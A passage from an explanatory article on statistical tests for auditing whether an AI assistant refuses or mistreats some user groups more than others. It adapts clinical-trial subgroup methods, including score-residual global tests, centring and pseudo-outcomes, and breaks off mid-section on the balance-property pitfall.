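# Global score-residual tests for auditing whether an AI system treats user groups differently

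## What does an audit for unequal treatment of users compare?

An audit for unequal treatment checks whether an AI system works worse for some of its users than for others. The auditor takes a log of past requests, groups the users by some recorded trait, such as age band or language, and compares how often the system made an error or refused to answer in each group. However, a handful of traits yields hundreds of possible groups, and among hundreds of comparisons a few will show alarming differences by chance. Statisticians who analyse clinical trials have the same problem with groups of patients, and one remedy they have proposed is a single test that covers every trait at once.

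### One record in a log

A record is one request to the system, together with its outcome and whatever the operator knows about the user and the request. This information can be limited, as it is in public chat logs. *WildChat* (2024), which describes a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations, lists the transcript, the country and state behind the user's internet address, a scrambled version of that address, the browser, and the languages the browser accepts, but not the user's age, gender or income.

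Even identifying individual users involves some guesswork. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops over time, counted each scrambled address in a later release of the same collection as one user. It first excluded 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks. Those addresses had produced 677,000 conversations.

The outcome also has to be constructed, because these logs don't have a column for refusals. In *RAW*, a study of whether users leave after a refusal, Kireyev (2026) had a language model label the first reply in each conversation, and used a second model where a content filter blocked the first. Where both models gave a label, they agreed on 89% of replies, so an outcome column built this way contains some mistakes. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse one user's request and answer a nearly identical one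 from another user. Kireyev's method relies on this randomness, which matters for any audit because two groups that a system treats exactly alike will still end up with slightly different refusal rates.

### The user and the subject of a request

Many requests involve someone other than the user. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of Lakisha, the user, who asks a chatbot to help her write a reference letter for Emily, the subject. The paper uses "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the user, and contrasts it with fairness towards the people whom a system ranks or judges, such as loan applicants. To measure first-person fairness, the researchers replayed the opening message of real chats with a different user name attached, across two genders, four races, 66 tasks and six models. Because replaying holds the request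 fixed, it misses any unfairness that comes from how different groups write or what they ask about. An ordinary log does contain that unfairness, but mixed with the effects of everything else that differs between chats.

Studies of refusal often vary the group a request is about instead of the group the user belongs to. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 templates for hostile requests and inserted each of 41 groups as the target, so that one version might ask for stereotypes about Mexicans and another for stereotypes about the French. They then compared refusal rates over the resulting 32,800 prompts. They note that the person asking never changes. Such results are easy to misread as evidence about users, but refusing more hostile requests *about* a group shields that group, while refusing more requests *from* a group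 gives its members less service.

Everything that follows concerns users.

### Testing one group

Suppose a company runs an assistant and has logged one request from each of 48,000 users. The assistant refused 1,920 of them, or 4%. The company records six traits for each user: age band (four categories), language (five), region (four), subscription type (two), device (three), and whether the account is new or old.

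The auditor notices that the assistant refused 120 of the 2,400 Portuguese speakers (5%) and 1,800 of the other 45,600 users (3.9%). The *null hypothesis* is that being a Portuguese speaker makes no difference and the gap is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, here about 0.01. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. An auditor who decided beforehand to reject the null hypothesis at any p-value below 0.05 would report a difference.

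That cut-off of 0.05 sets the rate of *false alarms*, so when no difference exists, the test will still report one 5% of the time. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a difference that does exist. If the assistant's true refusal rates were 5% for Portuguese speakers and 4% for everybody else, a log of this size would give the test a power of about 66%, so about one such audit in three would miss the difference.

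An auditor can start by presuming either that a model is fair or that it is unfair. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an "optimist", who presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, from a "pessimist", who presumes that it is unfair. The usual tests are built on the optimist's presumption, so an auditor who uses them adopts it too. This matters most for small groups, because the presumption is almost impossible to overturn with little data.

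### How fast the comparisons multiply

The six traits make 20 groups, and the auditor can compare each of them, not just Portuguese speakers, with everyone outside it. If the assistant treats everyone alike, and the comparisons are independent with a 5% chance of a false alarm each, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance of at least one, called the *family-wise error rate*, is therefore about 64%. The groups in a real log overlap and exclude one another, so the exact figure will differ, but it will still be far above 5%. The rate rises even with few traits. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* reports simulated trials with three irrelevant patient traits, in which each trait produced a false alarm about 5% of the time and at least one of the three did so about 14% of the time.

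The simplest fix is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the auditor acts only on p-values below 0.0025, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% however the comparisons depend on one another. The Portuguese speakers' p-value of 0.01 no longer qualifies, which avoids a false alarm if the gap was due to chance but misses a real difference if it wasn't. The correction lowers the power to detect the one-point difference from about 66% to about 29%.

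An assistant might handle older users and Portuguese speakers well overall, but handle older Portuguese speakers badly. To catch this, an auditor has to compare groups defined by combinations of traits, such as age and language.

| Traits combined | Number of groups | Average users per group | Bonferroni cut-off for this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 14,400 | 0.0025 |
| Two | 163 | about 4,400 | 0.0003 |
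| Three | 692 | about 1,400 | 0.00007 |
| All six | 960 | 50 | 0.00005 |

Including combinations of four and five traits brings the total to 5,399 groups. Testing just the single traits and pairs at an uncorrected 5% would produce about nine false alarms on average, even if the assistant treated every group the same. The groups also get smaller as their number grows. At the bottom of the table, the average group has 50 users and would be expected to have two refusals. About one such group in eight would have none by chance, and a group that the assistant refused twice as often as everyone else would be expected to have four. No test can reliably distinguish two refusals from four, and a cut-off of 0.00005 makes the difference even harder to detect.

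Six traits is a reasonable number to consider, but it can produce thousands of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that *n* yes-or-no traits make 2ⁿ combined groups. They give a European example with three such traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities, which makes 2,592 groups without counting age. Dividing data by type of request creates the same problem. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 votes from LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' replies, into between 100 and 600 topics. Finer topics were more informative, but each had fewer votes, which made it steadily harder to tell any two models apart. They chose 400 topics as a compromise.

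### What trial statisticians learned about subgroups

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that this makes the two groups alike on average, even in characteristics nobody measured, so a difference in their outcomes reflects the treatment. The size of that difference is the treatment effect. It varies between patients if, in one of their examples, quitting smoking improves older people's gums more than younger people's.

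Whether an effect varies between groups can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models*, reprint an example from the US drug regulator in which a new drug raises the response rate from 33% to 80% in one subgroup and from 4% to 25% in everyone else. The subgroup has the larger gain in percentage points (47 against 21), but everyone else has the larger gain as a ratio (6.25 times against 2.4 times). The odds of responding rise eightfold in both groups, so the effect doesn't vary on that scale.

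The best-known warning about subgroup analysis comes from the ISIS-2 trial, which gave aspirin or no aspirin to some 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Aspirin clearly saved lives, with 804 deaths from vascular causes within a month, against 1,016 without it. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, recounts that the investigators also split the patients by star sign, a deliberately absurd grouping. Among those born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 without, as if the drug did nothing for them. Among Capricorns, it seemed to halve mortality. Peto stresses that an analysis this noisy can just as easily miss a subgroup in which the effect really is different. The results are noisy because investigators recruit enough patients to estimate the overall effect, which is too few to estimate it within subgroups.

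*Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* (Sherry, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 379 cancer trials that had tested 4,148 subgroup effects in total. Only one trial had corrected for the number of tests. The trial reports included 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different patients. On a standard credibility scale, Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of these claims low or very low and none high. Such claims can misdirect research. For example, a stomach cancer trial called ARTIST found no overall advantage in adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy, but a possible advantage for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. A second trial in exactly those patients found no advantage.

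A subtler mistake is to test each subgroup separately and compare which results are significant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the reporting guideline for randomised trials, says that what matters is whether the effects differ between subgroups, which requires a test of the difference itself, called an *interaction test*. Only 65 of the 379 cancer trials reported one. The same mistake is easy to make with an AI system. If refusals rise significantly among Portuguese speakers after a model update but not among Spanish speakers, that does not show that the update affected the two groups differently. Interaction tests usually have low power, and the guideline also warns against reading a non-significant result as proof that two things are equal.

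### Asking one question first

The proposal examined here comes out of this experience. Before looking at any subgroup, the analyst runs a single *global test* of the hypothesis that no trait on a stated list makes any difference. *WATCH* (Sechidis, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a workflow for drug companies built around this order. The analysts fix the list of traits in advance, preferably before they see any results. They then measure the overall evidence against a treatment effect that is the same for everyone, and only after that do they rank the traits and draw the charts. If the overall evidence is weak, they treat the ranking as probably noise. They report the p-value as a measure of the strength of the evidence, without a pass/fail threshold.

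Chen and colleagues compare several ways to run a global test and favour one based on score residuals. Each patient has a score residual, a number that shows which way that patient's data would move the estimated treatment effect. The test gives one p-value that already accounts for the number of traits, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for multiple tests.

The trial test has obvious appeal for an auditor with 5,399 possible groups, but it may not suit this audit. The Portuguese speakers' extra refusals are a *level difference*, a gap in the refusal rate itself. The trial test detects an *effect difference*, where some change, such as a new drug or a new model version, moves the rate more in one group than in another. The assistant's log, as described so far, contains no such change, and nobody randomly assigned its users to anything.

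## How does a score-residual test find uneven treatment effects in a trial?

The most direct way to test whether a treatment's effect varies with any patient trait is to compare two regression models. The smaller model gives every patient the same treatment effect, and the larger one adds an *interaction term* for each trait, which lets the effect rise or fall with that trait. If the larger model fits much better, the effect probably varies. Harrell (2019), in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect, Estimating Patient-Specific Efficacy*, made this comparison for GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 40,830 people with heart attacks. Adding 20 interaction terms improved the fit slightly less than adding 20 meaningless terms would on average (p = 0.68).

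The score-residual test has the same purpose but fits only the smaller model, then checks that model's errors for a pattern. Suppose a drug helps older patients more than younger ones. A model that gives everyone the average effect will predict too little for older patients who took the drug and too much for older patients who didn't. The test measures this pattern for every trait and produces one p-value. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug company Novartis, describe it for measurements, yes-or-no outcomes, counts and times to an event.

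### A model with one effect for everyone

For an outcome measured on a numerical scale, the smaller model is:

predicted outcome = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + δz

Here x₁ to xₖ are the patient's traits, and z is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for a patient in the comparison group (a control). The treatment effect, δ, is the same for everyone. The numbers β₁ to βₖ are the *main effects*. The main effect of age, for example, is the part of the difference in outcomes between older and younger patients that is there with or without the drug. For yes-or-no outcomes, the same sum gives the logarithm of the odds. Chen and colleagues recommend including a main effect for every trait that the test will examine. When there are many traits, they shrink the estimates of these effects towards zero so that the model doesn't fit noise.

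The usual way to fit such a model is to maximise the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the observed outcomes. The log-likelihood is a sum with one term for each patient. At the best-fitting value of δ, a slight increase in δ would improve the fit for some patients and worsen it for others, and these changes cancel out. A patient's *score residual* is the rate at which that patient's term changes as δ increases. It is positive if a larger treatment effect would fit the patient better, and negative if a smaller one would.

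If the outcome varies normally around its prediction with a variance of 1, a patient's term is −½(y − predicted)², plus a constant. Its derivative with respect to δ is

s = (y − predicted) × z = r × z

where r is the ordinary residual, the amount by which the model missed. (Chen and colleagues call the function they differentiate a loss, but their formula has the sign used here.) For a yes-or-no outcome, s has the same form, with r equal to the outcome minus its predicted probability.

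This formula gives every control a score residual of zero, because z = 0 for controls, even though controls carry information about the treatment effect. For example, if older controls do worse than the model predicts, older patients may be gaining more from the drug than the model allows.

Replacing z with the *centred treatment indicator*, which is z minus the probability of receiving the treatment, fixes this. In a trial that treats half its patients, the indicator is +½ for treated patients and −½ for controls. The model's predictions stay the same, and only the meaning of the intercept β₀ changes, from the average outcome of controls to the average outcome of everyone (with the traits held at zero). But a control who does worse than predicted now has a positive score residual, because a negative residual times −½ is positive.

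### Eight patients by hand

The invented trial below has eight patients, one for each combination of age, smoking and treatment. The outcome is improvement on a symptom scale. The fitted model has a treatment effect of 6 points and main effects of −4 for older patients and −2 for smokers.

| Patient | Age | Smoker | Treated | Outcome | Predicted | Residual | Score residual, uncentred | Score residual, centred |
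|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | younger | no | no | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 2 | younger | no | yes | 15 | 16 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | younger | yes | no | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | younger | yes | yes | 11 | 14 | −3 | −3 | −1.5 |
| 5 | older | no | no | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | older | no | yes | 13 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | older | yes | no | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | older | yes | yes | 13 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

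The ordinary residuals average zero among both older and younger patients because the model includes a main effect for age, so they don't show the problem. The centred score residuals, however, are positive for every older patient and negative for every younger one, because the treatment added 10 points on average for older patients (from 3 to 13) and only 2 for younger ones (from 11 to 13). It added 6 points for both smokers and non-smokers, and the score residuals sum to zero in each of those groups.

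### From score residuals to one p-value

For each trait, the test multiplies each patient's trait value by the patient's score residual and adds up the products:

T = Σ xᵢsᵢ

With age coded as 1 for older and 0 for younger, T is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4. For smoking, T is −0.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 0. A trait with several categories gets a 0-or-1 column for each category, and a continuous trait enters as its value or rank.

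The analyst can use a *permutation test* to find out whether a T of 4 is surprising. If the treatment effect has nothing to do with the traits, any patient's traits could just as easily have been paired with any other patient's score residual. The test shuffles the traits among the patients many times, keeping each patient's set of traits together, and recomputes T each time. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight patients as older. One gives T = 4, the highest possible value, and one gives T = −4, so the p-value for age alone is 2/70, or 0.029.

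A global test combines the T values for all the traits into a single number. It first divides each T by its standard deviation across the shuffles, so that traits on different scales can be compared. The variance of T is Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σsᵢ² / (n − 1), which is 2 × 10 / 7 for both traits here, so the standard deviation is 1.69. The standardised values are 2.37 for age and 0 for smoking.

The *maximum statistic* is the largest of these, ignoring signs, which is 2.37. The two traits can be shuffled in 2,520 distinct ways. Age reaches a T of 4 or −4 in 72 of them and smoking in a different 72, so the global p-value is 144/2,520, or 0.057. This is twice the p-value for age alone because the test covers two traits, and a Bonferroni correction would give the same answer here. If the two traits were nearly copies of each other, the shuffles that made one look extreme would usually make the other look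 extreme too, and the global p-value would be only slightly larger than the p-value for one trait.

The *quadratic statistic* adds up the squares, which gives 2.37² + 0² = 5.6. If the traits are correlated, it also adjusts for that to avoid counting the same association twice. In the example, 160 of the 2,520 shuffles give 5.6 or more, for a p-value of 0.063. In the 16 additional shuffles, both traits have a T of 3 or −3, which is less extreme than 4 but gives a larger sum of squares.

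The maximum statistic suits a treatment effect that depends strongly on one or two traits, while the quadratic statistic suits one that depends a little on many. For real trials, Chen and colleagues use a normal approximation instead of listing all the shuffles, and standard software computes it almost instantly.

### What centring protects against

Centring does more than bring the controls into the test. It also protects the result when the model leaves out a main effect.

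Suppose a drug adds 6 points for everyone, older patients score 4 points lower with or without it, and the analyst leaves age out of the model. The predictions are now 2 points too high for older patients and 2 points too low for younger ones. With the uncentred indicator, treated older patients have score residuals of −2, treated younger patients have +2, and controls have zero, so the drug appears to work badly in older people. With the centred indicator, treated older patients have −1 and older controls have +1, which cancel out. This works because randomisation puts about the same share of older patients in each arm.

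Chen and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two simulated data sets of 200 patients, half of them treated. In both, a trait x₁ raises the outcome by 3 points per unit, and the treatment adds 3 points for a patient with an average x₁. The treatment effect is the same for everyone in the first data set but grows by 3 points per unit of x₁ in the second. Another trait, x₂, has no effect in either. They fitted six models to each data set and measured the correlation between x₁ and the score residuals.

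| Main effects in the model | Treatment indicator | Data with one effect for everyone | Data where the effect varies with x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | centred | no association (0.04) | clear association (0.64) |
| x₁ | uncentred | no association (0.03) | clear association (0.42) |
| x₂ only | centred | no clear association, but a lower p-value | association, but weaker |
| x₂ only | uncentred | **false finding** | association |
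| x₁ and x₂ | centred | much the same as with x₁ alone | much the same as with x₁ alone |
| x₁ and x₂ | uncentred | much the same as with x₁ alone | much the same as with x₁ alone |

Only the model with an uncentred indicator and no main effect of x₁ reported a varying effect where none existed. Each column comes from one simulated data set, so the results show that this error can happen but not how often. Chen and colleagues' larger simulations, with 500 repetitions and 30 traits, are better evidence. Centring made little difference when the true main effects were known. When they had to be estimated, as they always do in practice, the uncentred test gave miscalibrated p-values even with every trait in the model, while the centred test stayed close to its nominal false-alarm rate. The exception was the Cox model, the usual model for survival times, where both versions of the indicator give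 the same score residuals.

Centring has a more general justification. In *What Makes Forest-Based Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators Work?*, Dandl, Haslinger and colleagues (2022) write the outcome as a part that depends on the traits, plus a treatment effect times the centred indicator, so that small errors in the first part have little influence on the estimate of the treatment effect. They compared several methods for estimating how treatment effects vary, and found that the methods performed similarly in randomised data. When patients' traits influenced who got treated, centring was the main reason that some methods did well. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation for Observational Data using Model-based Forests* (2022) reached the same conclusion for several other kinds of outcome. Without randomisation, the probability of treatment differs from patient to patient, and the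 analyst has to estimate it before subtracting it.

### Two examples, and how to read the p-value

Chen and colleagues apply the test to synthetic data that imitate a real cardiovascular trial, with 2,263 patients on a drug and 3,344 on a placebo. The outcome is the time until a major event such as a heart attack. The drug appears to help overall (p = 0.036). The global test covers 19 traits, including age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and diabetic status, and uses the maximum statistic. Its p-value is 0.88 when the model contains a main effect for each trait, and 0.89 when a single risk score replaces those main effects. The test therefore gives almost no evidence that the drug's effect varies with any of these traits.

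A second example uses the same trait list but a different outcome, a blood marker of inflammation, and compares three doses with a placebo. The method doesn't require a yes-or-no treatment, so the treatment variable here is the square root of the dose minus its average. The quadratic statistic gives p-values of 0.011 and 0.0053 for the two versions of the model, and the maximum statistic gives 0.00008 and 0.00007. The two statistics can give very different p-values on the same data, which is a good reason to choose one in advance. Chen and colleagues caution that the trial was about 100 times larger than needed to detect an effect on this marker, so the test could pick up variation too slight to matter to a patient.

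The WATCH workflow includes a scale for describing such p-values in words. Sechidis and colleagues convert the p-value to a "surprise value", the number of heads in a row from a fair coin that would be equally surprising. A p-value of 0.88 is less surprising than a single head. They call the evidence against a uniform effect moderate when the p-value is below 0.25, noteworthy below 0.063, strong below 0.008, and very strong below 0.001. They acknowledge that these labels are arbitrary.

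The workflow has four steps: planning, checking and preparing the data, exploring the effects, and discussing the results with specialists from other fields. During planning, the team grades the outside evidence that each trait changes the treatment's effect, from "none" to "high". This usually leaves fewer than 10 to 15 traits. Adding more rarely helps, because the extra traits are unlikely to matter. In the final discussion, the team gives little weight to a surprising trait that had no outside support, especially if the global p-value is large.

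The paper's worked example shows why this caution is needed. In a simulation of 500 patients with 30 traits, the treatment effect depended fairly strongly on two of the traits. The global p-value was 0.084, only moderate evidence of uneven effects. The two traits ranked first and fourth. The results also suggested that the top-ranked trait acted jointly with another trait that had no influence on the treatment effect.

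### The result depends on the scale

The test can correctly find uneven effects under one model and none under another, because a treatment effect can be the same for everyone on one scale and differ on another. In the drug regulator's example from the previous section, the odds ratio is 8 in both subgroups, but the response rate rises by 46.7 percentage points in one and 21 in the other. Suppose that half the patients belong to each subgroup and that the trial is so large that chance hardly matters. A logistic model, which works with odds, fits all four response rates exactly if it includes a main effect for the subgroup. Its score residuals then average zero in both subgroups, and the test finds no uneven effect. A model that works in percentage points predicts the same gain, about 34 points, for everyone. Its score residuals average +0.032 in the subgroup with the larger gain and −0.032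 in the other, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the effect is the same for everyone.

The main effects matter here too. Without a main effect for the subgroup, the logistic model predicts one response rate for all treated patients, (0.80 + 0.25)/2 = 0.525, and one for all controls, (0.333 + 0.04)/2 = 0.1865. The odds ratio is then

(0.525/0.475) / (0.1865/0.8135) = 4.8

and its logarithm is 1.57, compared with 8 and 2.08 when the model includes the subgroup. Neither number is wrong, but they describe different things, and so Chen and colleagues want the analyst to settle the list of main effects in advance. (They give the correct value of 1.57, but the formula printed next to it averages the rates within each subgroup instead of within each treatment arm, which would give 2.04.)

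For yes-or-no outcomes, centring does not make up for a missing main effect if the treatment works and the subgroups start from different rates. In this example, the score residuals from the logistic model without the main effect average +0.032 and −0.032 even with a centred indicator, the same as those from the model in percentage points. The test is therefore comparing differences in percentage points, although the analyst believes it is comparing odds ratios.

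Statisticians disagree about which scale to prefer. Harrell argues for odds ratios, because differences in percentage points have to vary. A drug can't lower the risk of death by 4 points in a patient whose risk is only 2%, so any drug that works will seem to have uneven effects on that scale because some patients are sicker than others. In GUSTO-I, where the odds ratios showed no sign of varying, the better drug lowered the estimated risk of death by 1.1 points on average but by only 0.7 points for the median patient. Dukes, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Tests of Treatment Effect Homogeneity for Policy-Makers*, test differences instead, because people who set policy want to know how many patients a treatment will help in each group. They add that a treatment that helps some patients and harms others has uneven effects on any scale.

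Both sides have a point. Odds ratios are better for finding out whether a drug acts differently in different people, and differences are better for deciding who should get it. In the WATCH workflow, the team chooses the scale during planning, starting with the one researchers usually use to report that outcome. Choosing it after seeing the results would give the analyst a second chance of getting a false alarm.

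### Where the test comes from

The idea of testing score residuals against traits comes from *model-based recursive partitioning*, a method that Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik published in 2008 for dividing data into groups that need different models. In *Parties, Models, Mobsters*, Zeileis and Hothorn describe how the algorithm fits one model to everybody and tests whether its score residuals are related to any trait. If they are, it splits the data on the trait with the smallest p-value and repeats the process within each part. In one of their examples, the model predicts diabetes from blood glucose in 768 Pima women. The algorithm splits first on body mass index and then, among the heavier women, on age. This produces three groups, in which the odds of diabetes rise by 6%, 4.8% and 2.4% per unit of glucose.

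The first of these tests, run before any splitting, is already a global test. By default it covers every parameter in the model, so it can reject when either the treatment effect or the intercept varies. Chen and colleagues keep only the part that concerns the treatment effect and replace the tests of individual traits, which need a Bonferroni correction, with a single joint test. In the cardiovascular example, the older method gave similar p-values of 0.87 and 0.70. It is also less sensitive to centring because it removes the overlap between the score residuals for different parameters before testing.

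*Generalized M‐fluctuation tests for parameter instability* (Zeileis and Hornik, 2007) supplied the general theory behind the older method. If a parameter is stable, the running total of its score residuals, ordered by some trait, should fluctuate randomly around zero. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (Schlosser, Hothorn and Zeileis, 2019) showed that this test, the permutation test and a third approach based on ordinary residuals are all variants of one procedure. In many of its simulations, full score residuals worked better than ordinary residuals, and using the residuals' actual values worked better than using only their signs.

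A second line of work began in genetics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in only a few dozen patients. A standard regression can't estimate a separate effect for each gene when there are more genes than patients. *Statistical methods for microarray data* (Goeman, 2006) avoids this problem by treating the genes' effects as random draws from a distribution with mean zero, then testing whether its variance is zero, which would mean that no gene has an effect. In data on 38 leukaemia patients and 3,571 genes, the test statistic was 13.2, compared with an expected value of 2.9 if gene activity were unrelated to the type of leukaemia. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁴.

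To use *Goeman's global test* on a treatment effect, the analyst replaces each gene with a trait multiplied by the treatment indicator. The statistic is then, up to a constant, the average of the squared T values from the score-residual test. It is close to the quadratic statistic, but by default it doesn't standardise the traits or adjust for their correlation, so traits that vary more get more weight. The test is most sensitive to many small effects.

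### Pseudo-outcomes

The closest alternative to the score residual is an estimate of each patient's own treatment effect. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Sechidis, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Individualized Treatment Effects to Assess Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, calculate a noisy substitute called a *pseudo-outcome*:

ψ = (z − π) / (π(1 − π)) × (y − μ̂) + (μ̂₁ − μ̂₀)

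π is the probability of treatment, μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the patient's predicted outcomes with and without the treatment, and μ̂ is the one that matches what the patient received. The second part of the formula is the predicted effect, and the first part corrects it using the patient's actual outcome. The pseudo-outcome is *doubly robust*, which means its average approaches the right value in large samples if either the predictions or the treatment probabilities are correct. In a randomised trial the probabilities are known. Sechidis and colleagues then run the same permutation test on the pseudo-outcomes, with the same choice between maximum and quadratic statistics.

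In the trial of eight patients, π is ½ and the model predicts an effect of 6 for everyone, so the formula becomes ψ = 4s + 6. Patient 8 has a pseudo-outcome of 12. Pseudo-outcomes average 10 for older patients and 2 for younger ones, equal to the effects in the raw data. Multiplying every score residual by 4 and adding 6 doesn't change the order of the shuffles, so the two tests give identical p-values.

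The methods differ more when the models get more complicated. Sechidis and colleagues predict outcomes with machine learning, separately for treated patients and controls, so they don't have to assume that the main effects add up in a simple way. To avoid overfitting, they split the patients into five parts and calculate the pseudo-outcomes in each part with models trained on the other four. The score-residual test uses the same patients to fit and test the model, although this caused no visible problems in Chen and colleagues' simulations. On the other hand, the pseudo-outcome as given here measures effects only as differences, such as percentage points, and Sechidis and colleagues offer it only for measurements and yes-or-no outcomes. The score-residual test can use odds ratios or hazard ratios, and also handles counts and survival times.

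## What takes the place of the treatment when an AI system is audited?

Many audits have no equivalent of the treatment. Every user in the log of 48,000 requests had the same version of the assistant, so there is no treatment variable z. An auditor can still test whether the assistant refuses some groups more often, but this requires a different residual and model. If the operator changed something for a random share of users, the trial test can be used almost unchanged, but its result is about that change, not any gap between groups that already existed.

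### Two residuals from one model

Suppose the company gives a new version of the assistant to randomly chosen users. Let y be 1 if the assistant refused the request and 0 if it answered, let z be 1 for users with the new version, and let π be the probability of getting it. A logistic model for refusal is

log-odds of refusal = α + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ + δ(z − π)

The x's are 0-or-1 columns for user groups, the β's are their main effects, and δ is the effect of the new version. If η is the right-hand side, the predicted probability of refusal is p = e^η / (1 + e^η), and each record adds yη − log(1 + e^η) to the log-likelihood.

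The derivative of that term with respect to η is y − p. Raising α by one unit raises η by one unit, and raising δ by one unit raises η by z − π. The chain rule therefore gives two score residuals for each record:

- for the intercept α: y − p
- for the treatment effect δ: (y − p)(z − π)

If the assistant refuses a user to whom the model gave a 10% chance of refusal, the user's intercept residual is 0.9 on either version. With π = ½, the treatment residual is +0.45 on the new version and −0.45 on the old one. If a group gets extra refusals on both versions, its intercept residuals therefore add up while its treatment residuals cancel out. This makes the intercept residuals the better ones to test for level differences and the treatment residuals the better ones to test for effect differences.

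Trial statisticians have used both intercept and treatment residuals. They call a trait *prognostic* if it goes with a different level of the outcome and *predictive* if it goes with a different treatment effect. *Model-based Recursive Partitioning for Subgroup Analyses* (Seibold, Zeileis and Hothorn, 2016) tests both residuals against every trait, which doubles the number of hypotheses. One of its simulations shows why the intercept residuals aren't enough in a trial. The treatment raises the average outcome from 3.7 to 3.9 in half of the patients and from 1.9 to 5.7 in the other half. The treatment residuals show a clear pattern, but the intercept residuals show none because half of each group gets the treatment and both groups therefore average 3.8.

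### A version change that leaves the gap alone

Auditors are more likely to see the reverse case, a large level difference with little or no effect difference. Suppose the company tests the new version on a random half of 20,000 paying users and a random half of 20,000 free users.

| | Refused, old version | Refused, new version | Rise in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying users | 400 of 10,000 (4%) | 600 of 10,000 (6%) | 2 | 1.53 |
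| Free users | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | 1,400 of 10,000 (14%) | 2 | 1.19 |

The result of the effect test depends on the scale, as it does in a trial. A percentage-point model with a main effect for subscription type predicts a 2-point rise for everyone and fits all four rates exactly. The treatment residuals average zero in both groups, so the test detects no difference in effect between them.

The logistic model fits a single odds ratio of 1.28 for everyone. It predicts a rise from 4.4% to 5.6% for paying users and from 11.6% to 14.4% for free users. The treatment residuals average +0.002 among paying users and −0.002 among free users. With 40,000 records, these small averages give a standardised statistic of 2.9 and a p-value of about 0.004. The test therefore rejects and indicates that the new version harmed *paying* users more. This is correct for odds ratios, but an auditor who used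 it to decide which group gets worse service would pick the wrong one.

Neither version of the test examines the 8-point gap between the groups. If free users had gone from 52% to 54%, the gap would be 48 points and the test in percentage points would give exactly the same result. On that scale, the relationship is simple:

gap after the change = gap before the change + effect difference

Here that is 8 = 8 + 0. The effect test concerns only the last term.

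To test the gap, the auditor fits a model that contains the version but not the subscription type. This model predicts an 8% chance of refusal for anyone on the old version and 10% for anyone on the new one. The intercept residuals average −0.04 among paying users and +0.04 among free users. For free users, T (the sum over records of the group column times the residual) is 20,000 × 0.04 = 800. Its standard deviation across shuffles is 28.6, so the standardised value is 28, which is too large for chance to plausibly explain.

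### The zero-sum trap

The level test worked because the model had no term for subscription type. Chen and colleagues advise giving every trait under examination a main effect, but an auditor who does this in a level test will never find a difference between groups defined by those traits, however large it is.

The proof takes a few lines. Let xᵢ be 1 if record i comes from a member of group g and 0 otherwise, and let β be the coefficient of that column. At the best fit, a small change in β can't improve the log-likelihood, so the derivative with respect to β is zero. By the chain rule, this derivative is the sum of xᵢ times yᵢ − pᵢ:

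Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Records outside the group drop out because their xᵢ is zero, so the group's predicted refusals add up to exactly its observed refusals. The left-hand side is also the T that the level test computes for group g, which means T = 0 for every group with its own term. One category of a multi-category trait usually has no column, but its residuals also sum to zero because the intercept makes the residuals of all records sum to zero. When T = 0 for every group, the maximum and quadratic statistics are both zero. Every shuffle then gives a value at least as large, so the p-value is 1.

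In the example, adding a term for subscription type cuts T for free users from 800 to 0. The 8-point gap is still in the data, but it no longer appears in the residuals because the model now predicts it.

The proof doesn't require the model to be correct. Actuaries call the result the *balance property* and value it because it makes an insurer's predicted claims add up to the claims it paid. Wüthrich (2026) points out in *The Balance Property* that it comes from the fitting procedure and holds whatever process produced the data. Trial statisticians also use it. *Covariate adjustment and prediction of mean response in randomised trials* (2017) notes that a logistic model with a treatment term has residuals that sum to zero within each arm. Averages of the model's predictions therefore give trustworthy response rates for each treatment even if the rest of the model is wrong, but the same property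 makes the level test useless.

Several ways around the trap look promising but don't work:

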